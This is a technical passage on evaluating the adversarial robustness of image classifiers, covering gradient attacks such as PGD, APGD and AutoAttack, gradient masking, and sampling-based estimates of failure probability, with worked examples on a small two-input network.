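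With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2, a search on the two-input network starts at the random point (−0.1, 0.3). Here z1 = x1 + x2 is positive and z2 = x1 − x2 is negative, so only the first ReLU is active and the loss rises fastest when both inputs increase. The search moves to (0.1, 0.5), where the margin is 0.4. The next step would reach (0.3, 0.7), which the projection changes to (0.3, 0.6), where the margin is 0.1. One more step reaches (0.5, 0.6), where the margin is −0.1, so this point is a counterexample.

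If the search starts at the original input (0, 0), it never moves. Both ReLUs receive exactly 0, where a ReLU has a corner and no single slope. Software usually sets the slope there to zero. The gradient and its sign are then both (0, 0) at every step, so the attack reports failure although a counterexample exists.

A random start avoids the corner but may land somewhere just as flat. The two diagonals divide the square into four equal quarters, and the result depends only on the quarter in which the search begins:

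| Quarter of the square | Active ReLUs | Direction of the update | End of the search | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | (1, 0) | right-hand edge | −0.2 |
| Top | first | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 |
| Bottom | second | (1, −1) | (0.6, −0.6) | −0.2 |
| Left | none | (0, 0) | the starting point | 1 |

A single uniformly random start therefore fails with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. On a test set of 1,024 inputs like this one, none of which is robust, PGD would report about 256 as robust with one start and about one with five starts.

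### When the gradient is no guide

Restarts help here because the gradient is useful in three quarters of the square, but they help much less when it is useless almost everywhere. This problem is called gradient masking. It occurs when a network or its code makes gradients uninformative, which causes gradient-based methods to overstate robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), crediting Anish Athalye and colleagues, says that defences that mask gradients hide them without removing the weakness.

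Large scores are enough to make PGD miss a counterexample. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The network computes probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. At (0.1, 0) in the two-input network, the margin is 0.8 and the wrong class has a probability of 31%, so PGD moves right and finds a counterexample. Now multiply both scores by 1,000. No prediction changes and the radius is still 0.5, but the margin at (0.1, 0) is 800 and the probability of the wrong class is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰. Standard number formats round this to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at (0.1, 0).

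The same thing happens in published networks. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 81.30% of undisturbed test images. A strong gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left it right on 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Other attacks at the same ε brought it down to 40.22%. Merely dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD gave a far more accurate estimate. (The people who had trained the network weren't fooled, and had reported 43.17%.)

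Cross-entropy has another weakness when there are more than two classes. It rises as the probability of the correct class falls, but the prediction changes only when another class becomes more probable than the correct one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SDM* with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the most probable wrong class 20.24%, so the attack has failed. In the second, the figures are 34.74% and 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded. The cross-entropy loss is nevertheless higher for the failed attack, at 1.196 against 1.057. They estimate that PGD ends at such high-loss failures on 1.5% to 3% of images where another attack succeeds.

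Maximising the difference between the best wrong score and the correct one avoids this problem. The difference is simply −m(x), and the literature calls it the Carlini-Wagner or margin loss. It still grows with the scale of the scores, so in principle an extreme scaling could upset it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of scores:

DLR = (highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

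DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. The ratio is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

Later losses use probabilities again. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the probability of the correct class from that of the strongest wrong class. The paper shows that the gradient of this loss is a weighted mixture of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the correct class and one that raises the strongest wrong class. SDM first lowers the correct class's probability and then, in several stages, suppresses the runners-up so that one wrong class can overtake the correct one. Both do well on the robustly trained networks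 tested in their papers. But a loss computed from probabilities becomes flat when the scores are very large, as cross-entropy does, so neither replaces a test that is unaffected by the scale of the scores.

### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Any reasonable step size works on the two-input network. On a large network, big steps can jump back and forth across the best region and small steps may never reach it, so the user has to guess a good size. APGD (Auto-PGD), also from Croce and Hein, needs only the number of steps to be set and adjusts the rest during the search.

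The attack starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search ranges widely at first and later narrows to a small neighbourhood. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

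APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks with masked gradients, where the largest fixed step worked best. APGD can't escape a point where the gradient is exactly zero, because zero times any step size is zero.

### Attacks that minimise the change

PGD can stay within the ε limit by clipping its changes, but a minimum-change attack has to make the prediction wrong. That requirement has no useful gradient, because a prediction either changes or doesn't.

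Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replaced it with a penalty in 2017. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the ℓ2 version, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ),

where δ is the change and L is a penalty that disappears once the prediction is wrong. A natural choice for L is the margin, cut off at zero. The weight c sets how much a wrong prediction is worth compared with a small change.

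The two-input network shows why c is hard to choose. Suppose the search moves right from the origin by a distance t, so the expression is t² + c · (1 − 2t) until t reaches 0.5, and t² after that. If c is below 0.5, the minimum is at t = c, where the prediction is still right, so the search finds no wrong answer. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum is at t = 0.5, the true radius, where the classes tie. In practice the attack aims slightly past the tie. Nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attack runs repeatedly with different values. Cinà and colleagues note that most implementations use 10,000 steps for this by default, and had to reduce the number to fit a limit of 2,000 passes per image.

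DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which Jérôme Rony and colleagues published in 2019 for ℓ2 changes, does not use the constant c. The gradient determines only the direction of each step. The length of the change shrinks by a small percentage if the current point is a counterexample and grows by the same percentage otherwise. If the search starts from (0.6, 0) in the two-input network and uses 5% adjustments, the lengths are 0.6, 0.57, 0.542, 0.514 and 0.489. The last point is not a counterexample, so the length increases to 0.513. The search then keeps crossing the boundary, and the length of the shortest successful change gradually falls towards 0.5.

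FMN (fast minimum-norm), from Maura Pintor and colleagues in 2021, extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), borrows FMN's rule for its own attack. It describes the rule as shrinking the limit towards the smallest successful change so far whenever the current point succeeds, and widening it otherwise. The adjustments get smaller during the run, which reduces the zigzagging.

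A line search can also estimate a radius by running a fixed-ε attack at several values of ε. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues start from a small ε such as 1/255. If the attack fails, they double ε until it succeeds; if it succeeds, they halve ε until it fails. They then bisect. On the two-input network, starting from 0.15, an attack that always finds a wrong answer when one exists within ε would fail at 0.15 and 0.3 and succeed at 0.6. Bisection then gives a failure at 0.45, a success at 0.525, a failure at 0.4875 and a success at 0.50625, which is the estimate.

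This resembles a verifier's binary search, but a verifier raises the lower end of the interval only after a proof. Here it rises whenever the attack fails, so it can exceed the true radius. Suppose the attack has one random start and misses an existing adversarial example at ε = 0.6, which happens a quarter of the time. The search doubles ε to 1.2, probably succeeds, and bisects between 0.6 and 1.2. It never tests a value below 0.6 again, so the best estimate it can reach is 20% too high. The result is still a valid upper bound on the radius, but the final interval does not contain the radius.

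### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of defences with high reported robust accuracy, and other researchers had broken many of them. The original tests often used PGD with a badly chosen step size or a loss that favoured the defence. Guidelines for better testing existed, but Croce and Hein found that people who tried to follow them could still test a defence badly, because the attack had to be tuned again for each new network. They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with every setting chosen in advance. The user supplies only the network, the inputs, the norm and ε.

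| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the correct class | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Minimises the change, treating the boundary with one wrong class as flat at each step | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
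| Square Attack | Makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients | 5,000 tries |

An image counts as not robust if any of the four attacks succeeds. In a ten-class problem, the nine targets cover every wrong class. Targeting each class separately made APGD with DLR stronger in 35 of 36 tests outside MNIST. The targeted DLR formula uses the fourth-highest score, so AutoAttack can't run unchanged on the two-input network, which has only two classes.

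Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of one MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. No single attack would have been enough. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy gave an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48%, while APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 0.00%.

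Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, because random tries are a slow way to search 3,072 numbers. Its purpose is to test networks whose gradients mislead the other three. On the two-input network, a search that tried only the corners of the square would find a counterexample at two of the four, wherever it started. One of the CIFAR-10 defences used an activation function that makes the network's output jump. FAB found no counterexamples, the better of the two APGD attacks left 32.34% of the images correct, and Square Attack left 20.44%. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 52.4%.

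This gives a simple test for masking, because an attack that uses reliable gradients should beat one that uses none. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this test on its own defence. If Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, something is wrong with the gradients, but the robustness may still be mostly real. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of Croce and Hein's nine MNIST networks (and tied on the ninth), including one with a certified accuracy of 93.32%. The best gradient attack left that network with 94.88% accuracy, and all four attacks together left it with 93.96%. So the gradient attacks overstated its robustness by about one point, and the true share of correct and robust predictions is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

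AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and the public ranking RobustBench relies on it. But some results reported under its name don't use the full set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and states that its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the official ones.

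### Adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can't account for every defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) refers to a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues call for diverse attacks, evidence that they have converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack uses diverse attacks and adjusts its own step size, but someone still has to study how a particular defence works and design an adaptive attack for it. Croce and Hein accept this, and recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

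Two repairs cover many cases. If one part of the network has a useless derivative, the attacker can keep the true calculation in the forward pass and substitute a smoother function in the backward pass. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the two-input network, the ReLUs cause the stall, so the backward pass can treat an inactive ReLU, or one exactly at its corner, as having a slope of 0.1. At (0, 0), and anywhere in the left quarter, the gradient of the loss is then 0.1 · (1, 1) + 0.1 · (1, −1) = (0.2, 0). The search moves right until at least one ReLU becomes active, and then continues to a counterexample. Every start now succeeds, whereas one in four failed before. The substitution only guides the search, and the attacker still checks on the unaltered network whether the final point is a counterexample.

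The other repair is for defences that add randomness, for example by shifting or blurring the input differently each time. One gradient reflects only one random draw, and a change that works on this draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws before each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against a randomised CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, and measured 26.3%. For Square Attack, they averaged the result of each try over 20 passes. They dropped FAB because it returns points so close to the boundary that a little randomness is enough to restore the correct prediction.

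*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests its own defence, a detector of faulty products that shifts images at random, with an attack that combines BPDA and EOT. The attack differentiates through every component and averages over ten shifts per step. On two of three datasets it usually lowered the detector's scores 5 to 10 points further than ordinary PGD did, and on the third it was slightly weaker than PGD. Using more knowledge of the defence doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, so it makes sense to run both and count every success. People who design the adaptive attack on their own defence also have a conflict of interest, since a weak attack makes the defence look better.

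### The strongest attacks in recent tests

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the AttackBench comparison of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. The attacks that came closest to the smallest changes any of them found were σ-zero for ℓ0, DDN for ℓ2, and PDPGD and APGD for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) keeps Carlini and Wagner's penalty but adjusts its weight during the run, so it doesn't need repeated runs to find c. APGD was built for a fixed ε, so its high ranking shows how well a line search can work.

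In 2026 Scionis and colleagues asked which combination of attacks works best for a given query budget, counted in forward and backward passes. They chose combinations of minimum-change attacks using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The last column below compares robust accuracy at the standard ε on those 13 networks, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

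| Norm | Best single attack in AttackBench | Combination for 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero, PDPGD, FMN | AutoAttack doesn't cover ℓ0 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD or APGD | APGD variant, PDPGD, FMN | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | DDN | ALMA, PDGD, APGD variant | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | APGD | APGD variant, PDPGD, FMN | 0.2 points higher |

The APGD variant adjusts ε during the run, as FMN does. ALMA and PDGD are related to PDPGD. DDN was available for the ℓ2 combination but wasn't included, probably because the other attacks had already succeeded on the same images.

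The ℓ2 average hides some large differences. On one ImageNet network at ε = 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correct and the combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy there by at least 4.8 points. The combination also had a larger budget than AutoAttack used. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, and for ℓ2 it used an average of 372 to 7,006 passes per image. But even with only 4,000 passes, the ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks.

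SDM is the strongest recent single fixed-ε attack for ℓ∞. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 8/255, it beat PGD and APGD on every robustly trained network, by four to five points on average for CIFAR-10. Most of this advantage seems to come from the loss, because AutoAttack, which runs APGD with DLR as well as cross-entropy, was slightly ahead of SDM in six of eight comparisons and never behind by more than 0.22 points. SDM's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. On one large ImageNet network, SDM took 3.12 hours and AutoAttack took 111.92, with nearly the same result. At 16/255 and above, APGD is narrowly ahead of SDM in Liu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, although they write that SDM is best at every ε they tried.

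For ℓ∞ changes at the usual ε, six years of new attacks have lowered AutoAttack's estimates by fractions of a point on most robustly trained networks. Either the estimates are close to the truth or the attacks all miss the same wrong answers. Scionis and colleagues pooled only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that the results aren't reliable for networks with masked gradients. Only a proof can rule out wrong answers that every attack misses, and proofs are mostly infeasible for networks of this size.

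### Where the code comes from

Few people write these attacks from scratch. Croce and Hein distribute AutoAttack as a separate package, and five general libraries supply most of the rest. The last column lists some of the attacks that Cinà, Rony and colleagues took from each library for their 2024 tests.

| Library | Works with | Attacks in the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | PGD, DDN, FMN, DeepFool |
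| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | PyTorch, TensorFlow and several others | APGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool |
| CleverHans | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | FGSM |
| TorchAttacks | PyTorch | FGSM, APGD, DeepFool |
| AdvLib (Adversarial Library) | PyTorch | PGD, APGD, DDN, FMN, PDPGD, ALMA |

DeepFool is an early minimum-change attack that treats the boundary as flat, as FAB does. ART has the widest scope and also covers attacks that corrupt training data or copy a model. CleverHans is one of the oldest libraries and is now useful mainly for simple baselines. AdvLib is the most useful of the five for estimating radii. It has most of the strong minimum-change attacks, and Scionis and colleagues used its versions in 2026. In the 2024 tests, it was also the only library whose fixed-ε attacks accepted a different ε for each image in a batch. A line search needs this to run efficiently, because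 every image is at a different ε after the first few tries. Two libraries' versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength, so the attack's name alone doesn't identify what somebody ran.

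## How does sampling estimate the chance of a wrong answer nearby?

An attack looks for a single wrong answer, however unusual it may be, whereas sampling estimates how common wrong answers are. If the random change δ comes from a noise distribution D, the failure probability at x is

p = P(m(x + δ) < 0), with δ drawn from D.

The simplest choice is uniform noise within an ℓ∞ limit ε, which makes every allowed change equally likely. Then p is the fraction of the allowed region's volume where the network is wrong. Gaussian (normally distributed) noise is also common. It has no hard limit, and its standard deviation σ takes the place of ε.

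For uniform noise around (0, 0), simple geometry gives p exactly on the two-input network. If ε exceeds the radius of 0.5 by h, then

p = (2εh + h²) / (4ε²),

which is again about 9.0% at ε = 0.6, and about 1.0% at ε = 0.51. Nobody can calculate such a volume for a large network, so people draw samples and count.

### Counting failures

Plain Monte Carlo draws n random changes, runs the network on each and divides the number of failures, k, by n. It needs no gradients or access to the weights. Because the draws are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact confidence interval for p, called the Clopper-Pearson interval. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the value at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

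At ε = 0.6, a run of 100 samples might contain 9 failures, which gives an interval of 4.2% to 16.4%. With 900 failures in 10,000 samples, the interval is 8.4% to 9.6%. A hundred times as many samples make the interval about ten times narrower.

At ε = 0.51, a run of 100 samples contains no failures with probability 0.9901¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The estimate is then zero, although counterexamples exist. The interval still contains the true probability. If that probability is p, the chance of n samples without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n failure-free samples, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 samples. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval has an upper limit of 3.7/n.) The limit never reaches zero, so sampling alone can't prove a prediction robust, although a single failure is a counterexample.

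By the same rule, 100 samples establish little about one image. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues count an image as at least 99% reliable if no more than one of its 100 samples fails. An image with a true failure rate of 3% passes this test about one time in five. Averages over thousands of images are much more precise, because the errors on individual images mostly cancel.

The number of inputs to the network doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so estimating a given probability doesn't take more samples when the network has more inputs. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, restrict plain sampling to networks with few inputs because exploring the space around a point would otherwise take too many samples, but that reason applies to finding every failure, not to estimating how likely failures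 are. Sampling becomes difficult when failures are rare, because estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p samples. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, needed about 10,000 samples per image before their estimates settled. Aviation guidance cited by Levy and Katz allows the most serious failures at most once in 10⁹ operating hours. Showing that a network fails on fewer than one disturbed input in 10⁹ would take three billion samples without a failure, for each original input.

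### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought in a method from physics called multilevel splitting. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N samples from the noise distribution and compute their margins.
2. Find the margin that separates the lowest tenth of the samples from the rest, and call it the level. If this level is negative, use zero instead.
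3. Record the fraction of samples at or below the level, and discard the others.
4. Copy the remaining samples until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps, cancelling any step that leaves the allowed region or raises the margin above the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply all the recorded fractions.

On the two-input network at ε = 0.51, a tenth of the square has a margin below 0.167, and 9.9% of that tenth has a negative margin. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.0099, the true probability. Plain sampling would need fewer passes through the network for a probability this large, since the random steps use many. But for p = 10⁻⁹, nine levels take about 10⁸ passes with the 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per sample that Webb and colleagues used, while a reasonably accurate plain estimate takes 10¹¹.

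Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts collisions between cars. Exact verifiers had shown that 172 of the properties had counterexamples and 328 did not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10¹⁰ samples per property, and missed the counterexamples for 8 properties. On larger image networks, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

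If the true probability is zero, the levels get closer together and the procedure never ends. The user therefore sets a smallest probability of interest, and the program returns zero once the estimate falls below it. A zero can also be wrong if the random steps don't carry the copies through the whole low-margin region, because the samples may all gather in a part of it that contains no failures. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many input values.

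Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a leaner version called last-particle simulation, which keeps as few as two samples. At each stage, it deletes the sample with the highest margin and puts a copy of another in its place. It then moves the copy at random, keeping its margin below that of the deleted sample. With N samples, each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N.

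Tit and colleagues turn this into a pass-or-fail test. The user picks a critical probability, and the network passes at x if no failure turns up within a set number of replacements. With two samples and a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability equals the critical one, the test needs 64 replacements for a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for 10⁻³⁰. The number of replacements grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas the number of samples needed in plain sampling grows with 1/p. But two samples give only a rough estimate of p, typically off by a factor of a few thousand at p = 10⁻³⁰.

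The 1% error rate assumes that the random steps produce independent samples, which they do only approximately. On 225 questions about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the test passed every case that an exact verifier had proved, but it also passed nine that the verifier had rejected. Its decisions were the same in all ten repeats. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine wrong passes to their critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ still being too high. That seems unlikely for networks with five inputs. A cube with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region's volume would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ as long as the region's, which is finer than single-precision numbers can usually resolve. More probably, the two samples got stuck somewhere without failures, in which case a lower critical probability wouldn't help.

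The test is still useful alongside a proof, because a truly robust prediction always passes. For MNIST images at ε = 0.1, 85% passed, while a fast but incomplete verifier proved 22% robust, so the true share is between 22% and 85%. On ImageNet, the test took about 1,200 to 1,500 forward passes per image for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. These methods treat the network as a black box. Tit, Furon and Rousset later used gradients as well in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*.

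### Fitting a bell curve

Levy and Katz's method, RoMA, draws only about 1,000 samples and extrapolates from them. For each sample, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class, and it counts a failure when that confidence reaches a threshold, 60% in their tests. If the recorded values follow a normal distribution, RoMA can use their mean and standard deviation to estimate how often the confidence would reach the threshold, even if it never did in the samples.

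Before any transformation, the sampled values passed the Anderson-Darling test for normality on only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the other images, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transform, (v^λ − 1)/λ, choosing the power λ that brings the values v closest to a normal distribution. If the transformed values still fail the test, RoMA produces no estimate. In two experiments it completed 82% and 90% of the runs. The averages leave out the rest, which biases them if those images are unusually fragile or unusually robust.

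In one worked example, the wrong-class confidence averages 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%. Levy and Katz had drawn 10,000 samples for this image, so counting the roughly 400 failures would have worked as well. In another example, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations from the mean after the transform, and the estimated failure probability is about one in 10,000. The extrapolation matters in this case, but the samples contain almost no failures to check it against.

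The normality test can only detect departures from normality that show up in the samples, and two distributions can agree closely there while their far-tail probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. Levy and Katz's claim that the test guarantees the soundness of the score is therefore too strong.

A normal fit gives inaccurate estimates for the two-input network. At ε = 0.4 the margin has mean 0.733 and standard deviation 0.249. A normal curve with these values puts 0.16% of its area below zero, although the network is robust there. At ε = 0.6 the same calculation gives 5.4%, but the true figure is 9.0%. RoMA would correctly give no estimate in either case, because a quarter of the square has a margin of exactly 1, and no power transform can spread out identical values.

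### Replacing samples with a formula

If the margin is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no samples are necessary. With two classes, the margin after adding noise is itself normally distributed, so

p = Φ( −m(x) / (σ‖∇m(x)‖) ),

where ∇m is the gradient, ‖·‖ is its straight-line length and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. With more classes, the noise can cross the boundaries with several wrong classes at once, and adding up separate probabilities would count such cases twice. Han and colleagues handle this with a normal distribution in as many dimensions as there are wrong classes, whose correlations describe how the boundaries are aligned.

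Real networks aren't linear, so Han and colleagues propose two approximations. The Taylor estimator uses the scores and gradients at x. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages both over a few noisy copies of x, which makes the linear approximation more faithful at larger distances. Five copies were enough on CIFAR-10. For 50 images and a ResNet-18, plain sampling took almost 20 minutes on a GPU, the Taylor estimator 2 seconds and MMSE 6 seconds. (The text of the paper gives speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, but these timings imply about 600 and 200.)

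Both estimators become less accurate as the noise grows and as the boundary curves more. Han and colleagues prove error bounds that show this for quadratic boundaries. The estimates stayed accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained to have small gradients, which tend to be closer to linear. The network's confidence was a poor substitute for these estimates, partly because it doesn't depend on σ.

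The two-input network is a hard case because its gradient is zero at (0, 0), which also stalled PGD. With σ = 0.3, the true failure probability is 5.5%, but the Taylor estimate is 0% and MMSE gives 1.4% even with unlimited copies. MMSE's estimate is too low because it uses the average slope around the origin, which is 1, while failures happen mostly on the right, where the slope is 2. At σ = 0.1, the absolute error is tiny, but MMSE's estimate is below 10⁻¹⁸ when the true probability is about three in ten million.

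So a small absolute error doesn't make these formulas suitable for rare failures. Han and colleagues checked them against 10,000 samples per image, which can't resolve probabilities much below one in 10,000. Their own applications are less demanding. They pick out the most vulnerable images in a dataset and compare classes, finding for instance that their network was more robust on frogs than on airplanes. (Levy and Katz found the reverse, with another network, another kind of noise and another definition of failure.)

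### Samples inside a verifier

The 3/n rule works for any margin threshold, not only zero. Suppose the smallest margin among n random samples is 0.2. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of the allowed region has a margin below 0.2. Samuel Wilks worked out these bounds, called tolerance limits, in the 1940s. For any network, it takes 4,603 samples to be 99% confident that at least 99.9% of the region has a margin no lower than the smallest one sampled.

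Conformal methods are related, but their guarantee is about the next sample. If n + 1 samples come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so a new one falls below the previous n with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Here too, unlike in RoMA, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. The usual conformal method fits a simple model of the outputs to some samples, measures the model's errors on fresh samples, and widens its predictions enough to cover, say, 99% of those samples.

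*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) builds tolerance limits into a verifier. The verifier uses random samples to estimate the neuron ranges that CROWN needs, instead of calculating them, and then computes the usual linear bounds. With a stated confidence of at least 99%, it certified values of ε up to 3.62 times as large as ordinary verifiers did.

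Part of that gain probably comes from removing slack that the ordinary verifiers couldn't avoid. Some of it may come from missing counterexamples, because a tolerance limit allows outputs from a small fraction of the region to fall outside the range by any amount. Marzari and colleagues address the size of these violations with extreme-value theory, which extrapolates from the lowest samples to the true minimum. But such a certificate is not a proof, so a valid counterexample at the same ε wouldn't show that the program has a bug.

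### Is random noise the right question?

A failure probability is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a counterexample exists nearby. Webb and colleagues point out that a large network will almost certainly have one, so the verdict doesn't distinguish a network that fails once in a billion draws from one that fails once in ten. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) add that worst-case measures often carry over poorly from training data to test data.

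The robustness radius can also be used to grade networks on a scale, but Scher and Trügler argue, for two reasons, that it doesn't measure robustness to natural changes. They discuss it as the distance to the nearest counterfactual, which is mathematically the same as the nearest adversarial example.

One reason is the shape of the boundary. A second classifier, with margin 1 − x1 − x2, also has radius 0.5 at (0, 0), but at ε = 0.6 it fails only in one corner of the square, with a probability of 1.4%, compared with 9.0% for the original network. The other reason is the direction of the noise. If only x1 varies, uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, the original network fails 8.3% of the time. If only x2 varies by the same amount, it never fails, even though the nearest counterexample is the same in both cases.

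Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on two small datasets, using 10,000 samples per test point. The measures were correlated but ranked some of the points differently. Some of the disagreement on the larger dataset may come from the attack that supplied the distances, since an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. In general, the size of the disagreement depends on how much the boundary curves. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that if the boundary is nearly flat and faces in no special direction, the ℓ2 distance to it and the number of input dimensions are enough to bound the tolerance to random noise.

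The strongest objection to failure probabilities is that somebody has to choose a distribution that, in most applications, nobody knows. Uniform noise is popular because it is easy to sample. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the choice by searching a set of distributions for the one that causes the most failures. The resulting probability of a correct answer can't be higher than for any single distribution in the set, or lower than the worst-case verdict. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same change, this probability equals the worst-case verdict.

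In practice, the noise distribution is a mixture of a few Gaussians fitted by gradient descent, with the noise generated at low resolution and enlarged to the size of the image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 99.3% of predictions stayed correct under uniform noise and 6.3% under the PGD attack. Under the fitted noise, between 86.5% and 95.0% stayed correct, depending on whether the noise could adapt to the image or its label.

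These figures can overstate the true minimum but not understate it, although Wang and colleagues present them as conservative. The search may miss the worst distribution. Adaptive noise, which can vary with the image, should do at least as much harm as fixed noise, which is a special case of it. But 95.0% of predictions stayed correct under the adaptive noise and 91.1% under the fixed noise, so the search missed the worst adaptive distribution. As with an attack, a high figure may only mean that the search was poor.

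Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more when an adversary chooses the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise may not need separate attention if a network already resists attacks. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on the results of attacks such as PGD, also made their networks very stable under noise. Training on random noise barely helped against attacks.

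Their noise scores cover only images that the network classified correctly to begin with. Multiplying each score by the undisturbed accuracy gives the share of all test images that are right both before and after the noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Undisturbed | Uniform noise, ε = 0.03 | Uniform noise, ε = 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
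| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

At ε = 0.12 the network trained on attacks is clearly the best of the three. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, its accuracy is about ten percentage points lower than that of the network trained on noise, because it made more mistakes even without added noise.

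## Can samples say anything about the worst case?

A low failure probability doesn't rule out a counterexample close to the input, but two well-known methods do use random samples to report a distance. CLEVER measures how steeply the margin changes at random points around an input and uses the results to estimate a lower bound on the robustness radius. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a different classifier and gives a lower bound on that classifier's radius, with a known chance of error.

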